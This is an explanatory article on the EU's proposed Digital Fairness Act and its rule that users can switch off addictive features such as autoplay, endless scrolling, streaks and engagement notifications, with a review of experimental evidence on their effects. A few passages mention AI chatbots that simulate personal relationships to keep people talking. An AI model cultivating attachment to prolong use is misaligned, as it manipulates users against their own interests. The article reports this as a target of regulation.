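# The EU's 2026 plan to curb addictive features in social media and AI chatbots

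## What the Commission proposed in November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a consumer-protection law that would cover the design of apps, games, online shops and AI chatbots. It would require companies to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks (rewards for opening an app day after day). The same requirement would apply to AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep people talking. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal.

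Two days earlier, on 9 November, Bloomberg and Euronews had each described a leaked draft. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) led with deceptive interfaces, while Bloomberg's story concentrated on addictive features. According to a Serbian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *EU priprema zakon protiv zavisnosti od društvenih mreža i AI četbotova* (2026), the draft required companies to let adults, too, disable features that push them to spend too much time on a platform. A Chinese wire story on the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), named autoplay, streaks, and notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, and mentioned a right to turn off simulated relationships in chatbots.

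The published text seems to have kept to the draft on addictive features. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web on the day of publication, described the same off switch for adults, which would apply where a company meant a feature to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. Press reports give different examples. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) mentioned endless scrolling and pop-ups that encourage extra purchases, neither of which the Eastmoney story lists. But endless scrolling already appears in Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian account of the leak, so the difference probably reflects journalists' choices rather than a late change by the Commission.

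EU institutions have discussed addictive design for years, but mostly in resolutions and policy papers. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the term now appears for the first time in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text, meaning the articles that create duties. It appears in both the DFA and the KIDS Act, which was proposed separately in September 2026 and concerns minors.

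### Who decides, and which laws already exist

The Commission drafts EU legislation, and in nearly every field only the Commission can formally propose it. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend the draft. It becomes law only if both adopt the same text. Neither had taken a position on the DFA by 12 November, when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) went through the proposal article by article.

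The oldest of three existing laws relevant here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, which the DFA would repeal and replace. It forbids traders in any industry, online or offline, to mislead or pressure consumers before, during or after a transaction. In its opening memorandum, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the UCPD as a general safety net, but one drafted before the attention economy, influencer marketing and in-app purchases.

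The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, with extra duties for the largest, and has applied in full since 17 February 2024 (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The Commission already uses it against addictive design. On 6 February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the DSA (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for other systems according to the risk they pose.

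The UCPD is a directive, so it sets an aim that each member state writes into its own law. It therefore exists in 27 national versions, and the Commission blames the differences between them for fragmentation and legal uncertainty. The DFA would be a regulation, which applies in every member state as it stands.

The new regulation would keep most of the UCPD's substance, including the general ban on unfair practices, the rules on misleading and aggressive conduct, and the existing blacklist. It would also settle some points of interpretation, including one that directly affects social media. Consumer law of this kind protects a person's "transactional decision", a commercially relevant choice such as whether to buy. Somebody scrolling through a free video app isn't obviously making one, so Article 3(3) of the proposal counts the decision to continue using a service as transactional. *Assessing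 the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a consolidation of how the UCPD has come to be interpreted.

A second provision would have a greater effect on how cases run. Under the UCPD's general test, an authority has to show that a practice distorts, or is likely to distort, consumers' economic behaviour. Article 5(4)(c) of the DFA would make any breach of the new digital fairness chapter unfair in itself, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. An authority could then act against a company that failed to provide a required off switch without proving that the failure had changed users' behaviour.

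### From the first resolution to the proposal

Parliament had already called on the Commission, in a resolution of 12 December 2023, to propose legislation against addictive design and to close legal gaps on dark patterns, which are interfaces that deceive or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, a running record of the legislation, lists this among several such calls. Such resolutions put pressure on the Commission but don't bind it.

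The Commission was by then reviewing its own consumer law. The review, called a Fitness Check, covered the UCPD and two related directives, on consumer rights and on unfair contract terms, from 2017 to 2023. The Commission published it on 3 October 2024. The findings were mixed. In the DFA's memorandum, the Commission credits the three directives with having "delivered the regulatory certainty needed" for digital markets, but in the next sentence it reports gaps and legal uncertainties that significantly affect consumers and businesses. According to the European Parliament's blunter account, the directives had only partly met their objectives, for reasons that included weak enforcement and a lack of incentives for traders to aim for high standards.

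In a mission letter dated 17 September 2024, sixteen days before the Fitness Check came out, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the incoming consumer commissioner, Michael McGrath, to tackle dark patterns, influencer marketing, the addictive design of digital products and online profiling. Her staff presumably knew what the review would conclude, so the letter's earlier date may mean little.

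A public consultation followed, from July to 24 October 2025. In a note on its opening, Lewis Silkin (2025) said the concern about addictive design was that services push people to keep using them or to spend more money, and gave gambling-like features in video games as the example. Consumer organisations wanted tighter rules, while platforms such as TikTok saw very little need for them. Europe.Table's *Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reported in December that the consultation had shown broad support for binding rules, particularly on dark patterns and addictive design. This support reflects the views of those who chose to reply, not public opinion at large.

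In its 2030 Consumer Agenda of 19 November 2025, a five-year plan for consumer policy, the Commission publicly promised a Digital Fairness Act in 2026 that would cover addictive design features, with particular attention to children, as SCL's *European Commission presents 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2025) reports. A week later, on 26 November, MEPs passed a further resolution calling for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media and bans on the most harmful addictive practices, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. In February 2026, the Council also acknowledged a need to close gaps in the rules.

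Much of this pressure concerned children. *EU plans new rules targeting addictive design on TikTok, Meta* (Landauro and Foo, 2026), a Reuters report, covered von der Leyen's remarks in Copenhagen on 12 May 2026, when she discussed new rules on addictive design as a way to protect young people from companies such as TikTok, Meta and X. The KIDS Act took up the protection of children in September. The DFA followed two months later and covers consumers of all ages. Its off switch is of interest mainly for what it would give adults.

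The timetable slipped from an earlier target, reported in an undated MLex headline, *EU Digital Fairness Act set for early 2026*. The Commission's work programme for 2026 scheduled the proposal for the fourth quarter, and the Commission met that schedule.

### The three-part package

The Commission published the DFA, which bears the number COM(2026) 1100, together with two other proposals.

The smaller of the two, COM(2026) 1110, is a simplification directive meant to cut paperwork for businesses. It would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which covers matters such as the information traders must give before a sale, and the ePrivacy Directive, which covers privacy in electronic communications. The DFA also simplifies some rules. For example, influencers and other traders who don't sell directly to consumers would no longer have to state a geographical address when they promote a product.

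The other, COM(2026) 1120, matters more for addictive features. It would replace the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation, under which national consumer authorities work together on cross-border cases. The new version would let the Commission itself investigate certain large infringements and impose fines. But the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, and the UCPD's do not, because it is a directive. The Commission therefore calls turning the UCPD into a regulation "a legal precondition" for centralised enforcement.

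The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this a more important reason for the switch than the official one, harmonisation. That seems right. The UCPD already sets a common standard that member states may not exceed outside a few areas such as financial services, so a regulation would make the rules only modestly more uniform. It would add much more to the Commission's powers.

In mid-October, according to the Eastmoney report, the German government argued for amending the existing consumer directives instead of creating a new law that covers several fields. It also said the Commission had not sufficiently shown why the UCPD should become a regulation. If other governments agreed, the off switch could still be included in a directive, but 27 national authorities would then have to enforce it without the Commission taking action itself.

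### The rest of the law

The DFA has at least forty articles, and only one, Article 17, covers addictive features. Sibony and colleagues call the law's title a misnomer because it would govern unfair practices in shops and on doorsteps as well as on screens, and they would prefer "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation". Its best-known new rule is a general ban on deceptive or manipulative interfaces, which would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas the DSA's similar rule applies only to online platforms. The leaked draft also blacklisted ten dark patterns as unfair in all circumstances, including pre-ticked boxes that add products to an order, false claims that stock is running low, confusing double negatives and cancellation that is much harder than signing up. In games, companies would have to show what virtual currencies cost in real money and disclose the odds of paid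 loot boxes, which are bundles of virtual items with unknown contents. They could not sell loot boxes to under-18s, and players of any age could disable them. Influencers would have to label each paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and the brands that pay them would share responsibility. Free trials could not turn into paid subscriptions without the customer's active agreement, and online subscriptions would need a clear termination button. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, reports that the draft AFP saw prohibited fees that appear only at checkout. The published text bars personalised prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers.

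The remedies differ in strength, as the rules on notifications show. The draft blacklist included fake notifications implying that somebody has contacted the user, which no company could send to anyone. The same draft classed a genuine notification as an addictive feature if it had nothing to do with the user's own activity and was meant to pull the user back into the app. Companies could still send those by default, as long as users could turn them off.

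Articles 10 and 17 let the Commission add to both lists by updating the rules on dark patterns and addictive features through delegated acts. The Commission adopts a delegated act on its own, under powers granted by a law, without reopening that law. Sibony and her co-authors, who had already argued for such a mechanism, welcome it but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog is warier of applying it to the blacklist. Until now only the legislature could add to the blacklist, and EU law reserves the essential elements of an act to the legislature. The Commission's first addition would probably raise the question of whether a new outright ban is an essential element.

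The Commission's impact assessment puts the benefit of the measures at €13.7 billion a year. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) notes that this figure includes the value of lost time, which The Brussels Times left out when it explained the savings as money consumers would no longer waste on needlessly high prices and unwanted subscriptions. The Eastmoney report gives the financial part separately, as €88.4 billion in avoided losses between 2025 and 2035, against continuing costs to business of €678 million a year. Spread evenly over ten years, €88.4 billion comes to just under €9 billion annually, which would leave roughly €5 billion a year for time, though this rough calculation ignores any discounting. The totals cover the measures as a whole, so they don't show the value of the off switch separately, and any estimate in euros depends heavily on the value the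 Commission's economists assigned to an hour of people's time.

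## What counts as an addictive feature

Stanciuc writes that Article 17 of the DFA covers features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". Domínguez de Olazábal's wording is "compulsive or excessive use", and she reports that the article names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. The leaked draft also named notifications unrelated to the user's activity.

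Proving that a company designed a feature for this purpose takes evidence of intent, such as a memo setting a target for daily minutes of use, or records of tests in which engineers kept whichever version held people longest. Authorities rarely obtain such evidence. Under a foreseeability standard, they can instead argue that any competent company would have expected the effect from published research, complaints or its own usage data. The legal term is therefore wider than the everyday one. The explainer site *What is the Digital Fairness Act?* defines addictive design as features "intentionally crafted to prolong user engagement", which would exclude a feature whose makers never considered whether it would prolong use.

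To count as addictive, a feature only has to encourage compulsive or excessive use. An authority would not have to show that anyone in particular became addicted, and the label does not imply a diagnosis. Use is compulsive when people lose control of it and carry on or keep coming back although they want to stop. The amount of use is excessive only by some standard, which could be the user's own plans, the point at which sleep or work suffers, or what most other users do. Somebody who happily spends a free Saturday on a game could be playing excessively by one of these standards but not by another. Neither "compulsive" nor "excessive" has a settled meaning in EU consumer law.

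Most people may use a feature without trouble while a lonely or exhausted minority spend hours on it, so it also matters whose use counts. The UCPD recognises vulnerability through infirmity, age or credulity. Article 5(3) of the DFA would add personal circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes it. Sibony and colleagues consider this progress. If authorities apply the same idea to Article 17, a company could not defend a feature by showing that its average user uses it moderately. The circumstances would have to be grave, though, so ordinary tiredness would probably not qualify.

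The list of named features does not seem exhaustive, so a feature outside it could still qualify under the general test. Companies will care more about whether a named feature qualifies automatically, because they could then no longer argue that their own version of autoplay is harmless. The Commission's power to update the list suggests that named features do, since adding one would achieve very little if the list only gave examples.

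### How each feature holds attention

Autoplay starts the next video without any action from the viewer, often after a countdown of a few seconds. Viewers then have to press a button to stop watching rather than to continue. The effort is about the same, but people who are tired or only half paying attention tend to leave a default alone, so some of them keep watching when they would not have pressed play.

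Infinite scrolling has a similar effect on feeds. The app loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom, whereas numbered pages give readers an occasion to leave every ten or twenty items. The posts also vary in quality, and the next one might always be good, so psychologists often compare feeds to slot machines, which have irregular payouts.

Streaks give users a reason to return to an app after they close it. The count returns to zero after a missed day, so users have more to lose as the streak gets longer. Someone who misses a day after 400 days loses more than a year's record, even though the lesson or message they skipped is worth no more than it was on day three. On Snapchat, two users keep a streak going together, so whoever breaks it also lets down a friend.

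Notifications reach people who aren't using the app. Some follow from something the user did, such as a message that a friend has replied or a parcel has left the warehouse. Others, such as a message that other people are enjoying a video, are unprompted and mainly serve to make somebody pick up the phone, after which autoplay or the feed can keep them in the app. Domínguez de Olazábal doesn't mention notifications in her account of the published article, but she introduces her examples with "such as", so the omission probably means little. The list's AI item concerns chatbots that simulate a relationship, which rely on users' attachment instead.

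Earlier Commission documents named designs that are not among the examples Domínguez de Olazábal gives from Article 17. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, a working paper included pull-to-refresh, where users drag a feed down to load new posts, and ephemeral content, which disappears after a while and so rewards frequent checking. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA add read receipts, which show senders that someone has opened their message.

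They are obvious candidates for a delegated act, although Parliament or the Council can normally object to one before it takes effect. The Commission's power to add them partly answers an objection from the law firm Freshfields, which said before the proposal came out that bans on a list of today's design features may be too specific to deal with new ones. Freshfields also warned that prescriptive design rules stop the rapid experiments through which digital services improve. A duty to add a switch restricts experiments much less than a ban would, but a team testing a new way to bring users back can't know whether the Commission will list it the following year.

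Letting the Commission extend the list of addictive features raises less constitutional doubt than letting it extend the blacklist of dark patterns, because the legislature would set both the general test and the consequence in Article 17. If the Commission added pull-to-refresh to the list, it would apply that test and consequence to one more design without prohibiting anything.

### Services that sell nothing

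Article 17 isn't confined to social media. The DFA applies to any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever the trader has its headquarters, and so to games, streaming services, dating apps, news sites and online shops. Streaming shows the difference from the DSA, whose platform duties apply to services that publish what their users upload. YouTube is such a service. Netflix, which licenses or produces its own catalogue, is not, but under the DFA both would have to offer a control for autoplay. (Netflix already has one.)

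In its memorandum, the European Commission limits the new rules to business-to-consumer commercial practices, a basic term in consumer law. This would presumably exclude chat software that a firm buys for its staff and a forum that someone runs as a hobby.

Article 3(3) matters because many of the services covered by the limits are free, while consumer law developed around purchases. The UCPD defines a transactional decision as one about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right, and it includes decisions not to act. The EU's Court of Justice read the term broadly in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), when it held that deciding to enter a shop is transactional. The Commission went further in its 2021 guidance on the directive and gave scrolling through a feed as an example, but guidance doesn't bind courts. Article 3(3) would make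 that reading law. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the measures under consideration in early 2025 already included a broader definition of "transactional decision" that would give consumers more control over engagement features.

Article 3(3) protects a viewer's decision to keep watching, even if the viewer buys nothing. Suppose a free video app earns its revenue from advertising, so that another half hour of viewing makes the company money while the viewer spends only time. If consumer law protected only purchases, an authority would have to find one, perhaps a subscription that the viewer took out along the way. Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation, whom Kitson quotes, welcomed the DFA as a way for people to regain control over "how much time and money they spend online", and without Article 3(3) the law would do much less to protect their time.

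Article 3(3) matters less for Article 17, because Article 5(4)(c) already makes a missing off switch unfair without proof that anybody's behaviour changed. It matters more when an authority relies on the general ban on unfair practices, for instance against a design that Article 17 doesn't cover. The authority would then have to show that the design made people carry on when they would otherwise have stopped. Oddly, the law would treat carrying on as a decision, even though autoplay and endless scrolling work by sparing people one. The definition allows this because it has always included decisions not to act, but the authority would still have to work out when a viewer would have left if the app had given them an occasion to.

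### Dark patterns, good content and recommendations

Article 10 bans interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". Dark patterns lead people to make choices they would not have made with a plainer interface. But an addictive feature can work without deceiving anyone. TikTok users already know that another video will follow, so a notice telling them this would not change their behaviour.

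Some campaigners and researchers reject such a clear separation. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), a position paper from the digital-rights network where Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy adviser, proposes treating addictive design as manipulative, and presuming it unfair, when it removes cues to disengage or uses emotional profiling. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, described the DFA as a chance to blacklist addictive practices together with manipulative and deceptive ones. The Commission instead put them in different articles, banning dark patterns but providing only an off switch for addictive features.

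Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some Article 17 features might be unlawful as manipulation even if users can turn them off. There is a textual argument that they are. Continuing to use a service is a transactional decision under Article 3(3), and autoplay leads some people to continue who would otherwise have stopped. Autoplay therefore distorts their economic behaviour, and Article 10 bans interfaces that do this materially.

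The argument is probably too broad. It would ban nearly every addictive feature and make Article 17 pointless, and courts avoid readings that make a provision pointless. The definition of material distortion also weakens the argument. Under the UCPD, materially distorting behaviour means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an *informed* decision, and the DFA, which carries over the substance of the directive, presumably keeps that definition. A visible countdown with a cancel button deprives nobody of information. If the button is tiny or moves, or the setting turns itself back on after each update, the company has added a dark pattern to an addictive feature, and Article 10 should apply to the dark pattern. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to make clear that an off switch is no defence to manipulation, and a sentence in the law would settle that more cheaply than litigation.

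Article 17 does not cover good content, such as a series whose story keeps people up late. A rough way to tell a feature from content is to ask whether the company could remove it and leave everything else in place. Autoplay is a feature by this test because viewers can turn it off and still watch every episode. The plot is content because removing it would change the episodes themselves.

Personalised recommendation is harder to classify. A recommender system is software that ranks posts or picks videos, usually from data on what the user has watched, clicked or skipped. It chooses what the user sees next, while autoplay and endless scrolling keep the content coming. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a think-tank report from before the proposal, also treats addictive design features and personalisation practices as separate topics. In practice they depend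 on each other, because few people would scroll through random posts for long.

Article 17 probably doesn't cover recommender systems by name. They are missing from Domínguez de Olazábal's list of features and from press accounts of the leaked draft, and the DFA's articles on personalisation, 12 and 13, deal with advertising and prices. The omission looks deliberate, since the options discussed in early 2025 included letting users opt out of algorithm-driven recommendations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. An authority could still apply the general test to a system tuned to maximise viewing time, because the company can hardly fail to foresee the effect. The company would reply that the system finds what people like, and that the Commission considered covering it and chose not to. A delegated act could settle the matter, but adding recommender systems would be a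 far bigger step than adding pull-to-refresh, and it would again raise doubt about what the Commission may decide alone. For now, it is safer to assume that users who turn off endless scrolling will get the same personalised feed in pages. On the largest platforms, the DSA already entitles them to a version without profiling.

### Hard cases

Streaks, which count consecutive days of use, are on the list, and a language app's streak probably qualifies as addictive. It helps people do something they have chosen to do, and ten minutes of Spanish a day is hardly excessive, but it can become compulsive. A learner on day 400 who taps through the easiest exercise just before midnight, and learns nothing, is doing it to keep the count going. The makers of such apps can foresee this. Duolingo offers a "streak freeze" that protects the count on a missed day, which suggests that it knows how much its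 users mind losing it. The company would only have to let people turn the streak off, so learners who find it useful could keep it.

*What is the Digital Fairness Act?* uses the phrase "without user initiation" in its definition of autoplay. A streaming service uses autoplay when it starts the next episode by itself, however good the series is. The cliffhanger that makes viewers want the episode is content. Music is less clear, because a listener who presses play on an album has asked for all its tracks. The second track therefore doesn't really start without user initiation, but anything the app picks after the album ends does.

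An endless feed in date order matches the list because it scrolls without interruption, even though it has no personalised ranking. Whether it would also meet the general test depends on how much there is to read. Someone who follows forty friends soon reaches posts they have already seen and has a reason to stop, but with four thousand accounts they may never reach that point. An online shop that loads all its garden hoses on one endless page also matches the list, though very few people would scroll through it compulsively. If listed features count automatically, the shop would still need a switch, which would be unnecessary but inexpensive.

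The draft described notifications that are unrelated to the user's activity in the app and meant to pull the user back in. Breaking-news alerts meet the first condition, except, arguably, when readers have signed up for that kind of news. Only some meet the second. An alert that an earthquake has closed Lisbon airport is useful even to people who never open the app, while one that reads "You won't believe what the minister just said" is useless until they tap on it. Most news apps send both kinds, so an authority would have to assess them separately.

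### Books and television

The day after the proposal came out, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, called addictive design a "made-up category". Patrick Grady, its head of European tech, argued that defining it by "compulsive" or "excessive" use "only begs the question" whether a range of engaging media, "from books to television", is addictive. He also said there was no clinical evidence that the features cause addiction, but that objection is about harm and is independent of the one about definition.

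Strictly speaking, the definition is not circular. The DFA explains addictive features by the compulsive use they produce, but "compulsive" and "excessive" have meanings that don't depend on those features. A researcher can find out whether somebody keeps opening an app against their own wishes without knowing which features it has. Grady's examples point to a different complaint, that the definition is too broad.

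Books don't fit Article 17, which concerns features that a company can disable without changing the content, because a novel has no such feature. Chapters and a last page also give readers places to stop, and a publisher can't rearrange a novel overnight after finding in a test that another version keeps readers up longer. Domínguez de Olazábal objects to companies "continuously testing how to keep us online beyond our intentions".

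Television is a harder case. Broadcasters have always run one programme into the next without asking viewers, and schedulers plan an evening to keep them on the channel, which amounts to autoplay. Article 17 belongs to the DFA's chapter on digital fairness, so it presumably doesn't cover conventional broadcasting, but that doesn't explain why the same technique should be acceptable on television and a problem on a phone. Defenders of the DFA can say that an app draws on a practically unlimited supply, adapts it to each person and is in their pocket all day. These differences of degree seem large enough to justify regulating apps first, but Grady is right that they don't put apps in a category of their own.

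His prediction of "arbitrary and inconsistent enforcement decisions" is more plausible, because the word "excessive" doesn't give designers a clear limit. This hardly matters for the listed features, since a company knows whether it has autoplay. For anything else, the company has to guess what counts as excessive, and authorities in 27 countries may reach different conclusions. Consumer law has long used open standards such as "unfair", which courts define case by case, but the companies in the early cases bear the cost of finding out what the standard means.

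EDRi's criterion, whether a design removes cues to disengage, would be easier to apply because an authority could check it by looking at the interface. It fits autoplay and endless scrolling well, but not streaks, which leave all those cues in place and add a reason to come back the next day.

Another possible standard is whether a feature leads people to use an app more than they intended. Some apps let people set a daily time limit, and the company can see how many of them set one and then override it. A feature that regularly leads people to exceed their own limits would be excessive by their own measure, so officials would not have to decide how much scrolling is good for people. This standard would be less useful for the many people who never set a limit, and a company could avoid producing such evidence by no longer offering limits.

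## Whether these features cause compulsive use

Grady's other objection was that the Commission "could not cite any clinical evidence" that the features cause addiction. Both sides tend to treat three different claims as one. The weakest is that the features make people use an app for longer. The second is that people don't want the extra time. This needs further evidence, since somebody who watches three episodes instead of two because of autoplay may be happy about it. The strongest is that the features cause addiction or damage health, which needs more evidence still, because people can regret an evening on TikTok without being ill.

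Article 17's test is compulsive or excessive use, so it depends mainly on whether people want to spend the extra time. The Commission would need a diagnosis only to justify calling the features "addictive" in the medical sense.

### What the medical manuals recognise

The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-11, names two behavioural addictions, gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Doctors diagnose gaming disorder when a person loses control over gaming, lets it crowd out the rest of their life and continues despite harm, normally for at least a year. The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder but lists internet gaming only as a condition for further study. Neither includes social media addiction, and *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to define it.

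Grady is therefore right that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. ITIF's further claim that "it cannot be diagnosed" is slightly too strong, because ICD-11 has a residual category for other addictive behaviours, and some researchers have proposed using it for severe cases. The condition's absence from the manuals also does not prove that nobody suffers from it. The WHO's member states adopted gaming disorder as a diagnosis only in 2019, after people had played video games for decades.

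Questionnaires can make addiction look very common. In a survey of about 2,000 American adults by Allcott and co-authors, 84% often or always had at least one experience that the researchers class as part of moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one that they class as more severe. But the survey's list includes checking the phone immediately on waking, which over 70% of participants did. With rates this high, the scale probably measures common habits more than illness.

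### Whether the features lengthen use

The most direct evidence concerns autoplay. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (Schaffner et al., 2024) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which 76 American Netflix users were split at random into two equal groups. One group turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days and the other kept it on. A browser extension checked the setting, and participants obtained their viewing records from Netflix and shared them. Turning autoplay off cut viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by about 18 minutes, after adjusting for how much each group had watched in the previous six months. Participants had watched about 50 minutes a day before the study, so the effect was large, even though the average gap between videos grew by only 24 seconds.

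The figure of 21 minutes is probably too high. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, presumably because it made them think about Netflix, and viewing rose less in the group without autoplay. The records also include anything Netflix played, even if nobody was watching. Schaffner and colleagues consider the records a reasonable proxy for viewing because they used them for both groups. But autoplay keeps videos running when nobody is watching, and several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, so some of the difference may be episodes that nobody saw. On the other hand, the researchers excluded anyone who had ever turned autoplay off, and so perhaps the people it bothered most. The fall in session length is more convincing than the daily total, because sessions in the comparison group stayed about as long as before.

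Infinite scrolling is harder to test from outside a company, because an app such as TikTok doesn't offer a version with pages. Schaffner and colleagues suggested measuring it next, but three later studies interrupted scrolling instead of removing it. In *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), 72 people spent a week using an app that showed a reminder after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. *Can't Stop* (2026) tested gradual visual and vibrating prompts on people scrolling through short videos. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026), 84 people watched YouTube Shorts in a laboratory for up to half an hour, and a live view of themselves on the screen helped viewers stop.

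That last result fits the idea that people keep scrolling because nothing prompts them to leave. It doesn't show that numbered pages would be enough of a prompt, because seeing one's own blank face is a much stronger cue than a "next page" button. Other strong interruptions, such as a doorbell, would also stop people scrolling.

The results on notifications seem to conflict. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 205 participants, in which turning off notifications for a week changed neither how often people checked their phones nor how long they spent on them. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), a statistics paper, reanalyses a week-long Netflix test on about 2,000 members, in which push messages, such as a reminder about a new show, made people more likely to watch something that day.

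Both results can be true. Netflix measured viewing only on Netflix, and a message that draws somebody there may take time from another app. People without notifications may also open their phones to see what they have missed, and trial participants did report more fear of missing out. A notification can therefore increase use of one service without adding to total screen time. An authority applying Article 17 would have to decide whether to consider time on the service or total screen time, because the article covers features of a particular service, while people often complain about their overall phone use.

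Personalised ranking probably falls outside Article 17's list, but researchers have tested it on far more people than they have autoplay. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another), which is a modest effect. Switching the other way lowered it by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance.

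Part of the reason may be that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues explain a similar asymmetry in political attitudes this way. But the two groups also differed from the start, because most people on the chronological feed had presumably chosen it over X's default. If other features have similarly lasting effects, turning one off after years of use will reverse only part of its effect.

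There seems to be no comparable experiment on streaks, and the case against them still rests on psychologists' knowledge that people dislike losing things. Companies could easily run such experiments. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) draws on a Netflix experiment with 8,559,252 subscribers, in which the company withheld 60 days of updates to its recommendation system from a control group. A test of that size on autoplay would make the one with 76 volunteers unnecessary. For now, there is good but limited evidence that autoplay lengthens viewing and that notifications bring people back to a particular service. The evidence on endless scrolling is indirect.

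### Whether people want the extra time

Economists study addiction without relying on a diagnosis by looking for habit formation, meaning that use today increases use later, and self-control problems, meaning that people plan to use less and then fail to. Allcott and his co-authors tested for both in 2020 among the adults in their survey, whom they had recruited through Facebook advertisements. An Android app recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

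To test for habit formation, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group.

The test for self-control let some participants set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. It offered no money, and nobody had to use the tool, but 89% did, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they were content with how much they scrolled.

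Allcott and colleagues used these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over a hundred for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The sample wasn't representative, although reweighting it to match the American population raises the estimate. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits, so a tool that people had to find for themselves would probably have had a smaller effect. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most of these apps. The effect today could be larger or smaller, but it is unlikely to have disappeared.

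The experiment doesn't show which features are responsible. People might overuse Instagram because of endless scrolling, because their friends are on it, or because they are putting off an unpleasant task. The 48 minutes of unwanted use a day is a figure for whole apps, and nobody knows how much of it would remain if a company removed everything on the Article 17 list.

Allcott and colleagues suggest a useful test for whether a single feature is addictive. It is addictive if people deciding in advance would rather not have it, but use it when it is there. A feature they would choose to have is merely engaging, even if it makes them stay longer.

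The Netflix study comes close to applying this test to autoplay. After trying Netflix without it, about half of the participants planned to turn it back on, a third planned to leave it off, and the rest were undecided. One who wanted it back disliked having to leave a comfortable position to find the remote. Another participant had begun to notice how many episodes went by, counting them by how often the remote was needed. By the economists' test, autoplay would be a convenience for those who planned to turn it back on and addictive for some of those who planned to leave it off. These plans are an imperfect measure of preference, though, because some people wanted autoplay back only because they were used to it, and none of the participants knew yet that it had lengthened viewing.

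Before the study, 95% of the participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. This could mean that the extra viewing is harmless, but people aren't very good judges of their own control. *Digital Addiction* (2021), the original paper on the social media experiment, reports that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, and that participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps. Still, the Netflix participants' answers give some reason to doubt that most viewers feel trapped by autoplay there. Netflix also earns its money mainly from subscriptions and offers long programmes that people usually pick by name, so viewers may mind autoplay less there than on an app that chooses every video for them.

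The trial on notifications gives less support to the idea that people use their phones against their will. Without notifications, participants felt checking their phones was less of a habit, but they didn't feel more in control or report less overuse.

### Whether they damage health

When people use social media less, they feel slightly better. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, participants paid to cut down improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an overall measure of well-being, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. The improvement came mostly from better concentration. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance, as was the limit-setting tool's effect on overall well-being. Earlier experiments in which people left Facebook or Instagram for four or five weeks produced gains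 of about the same size or smaller.

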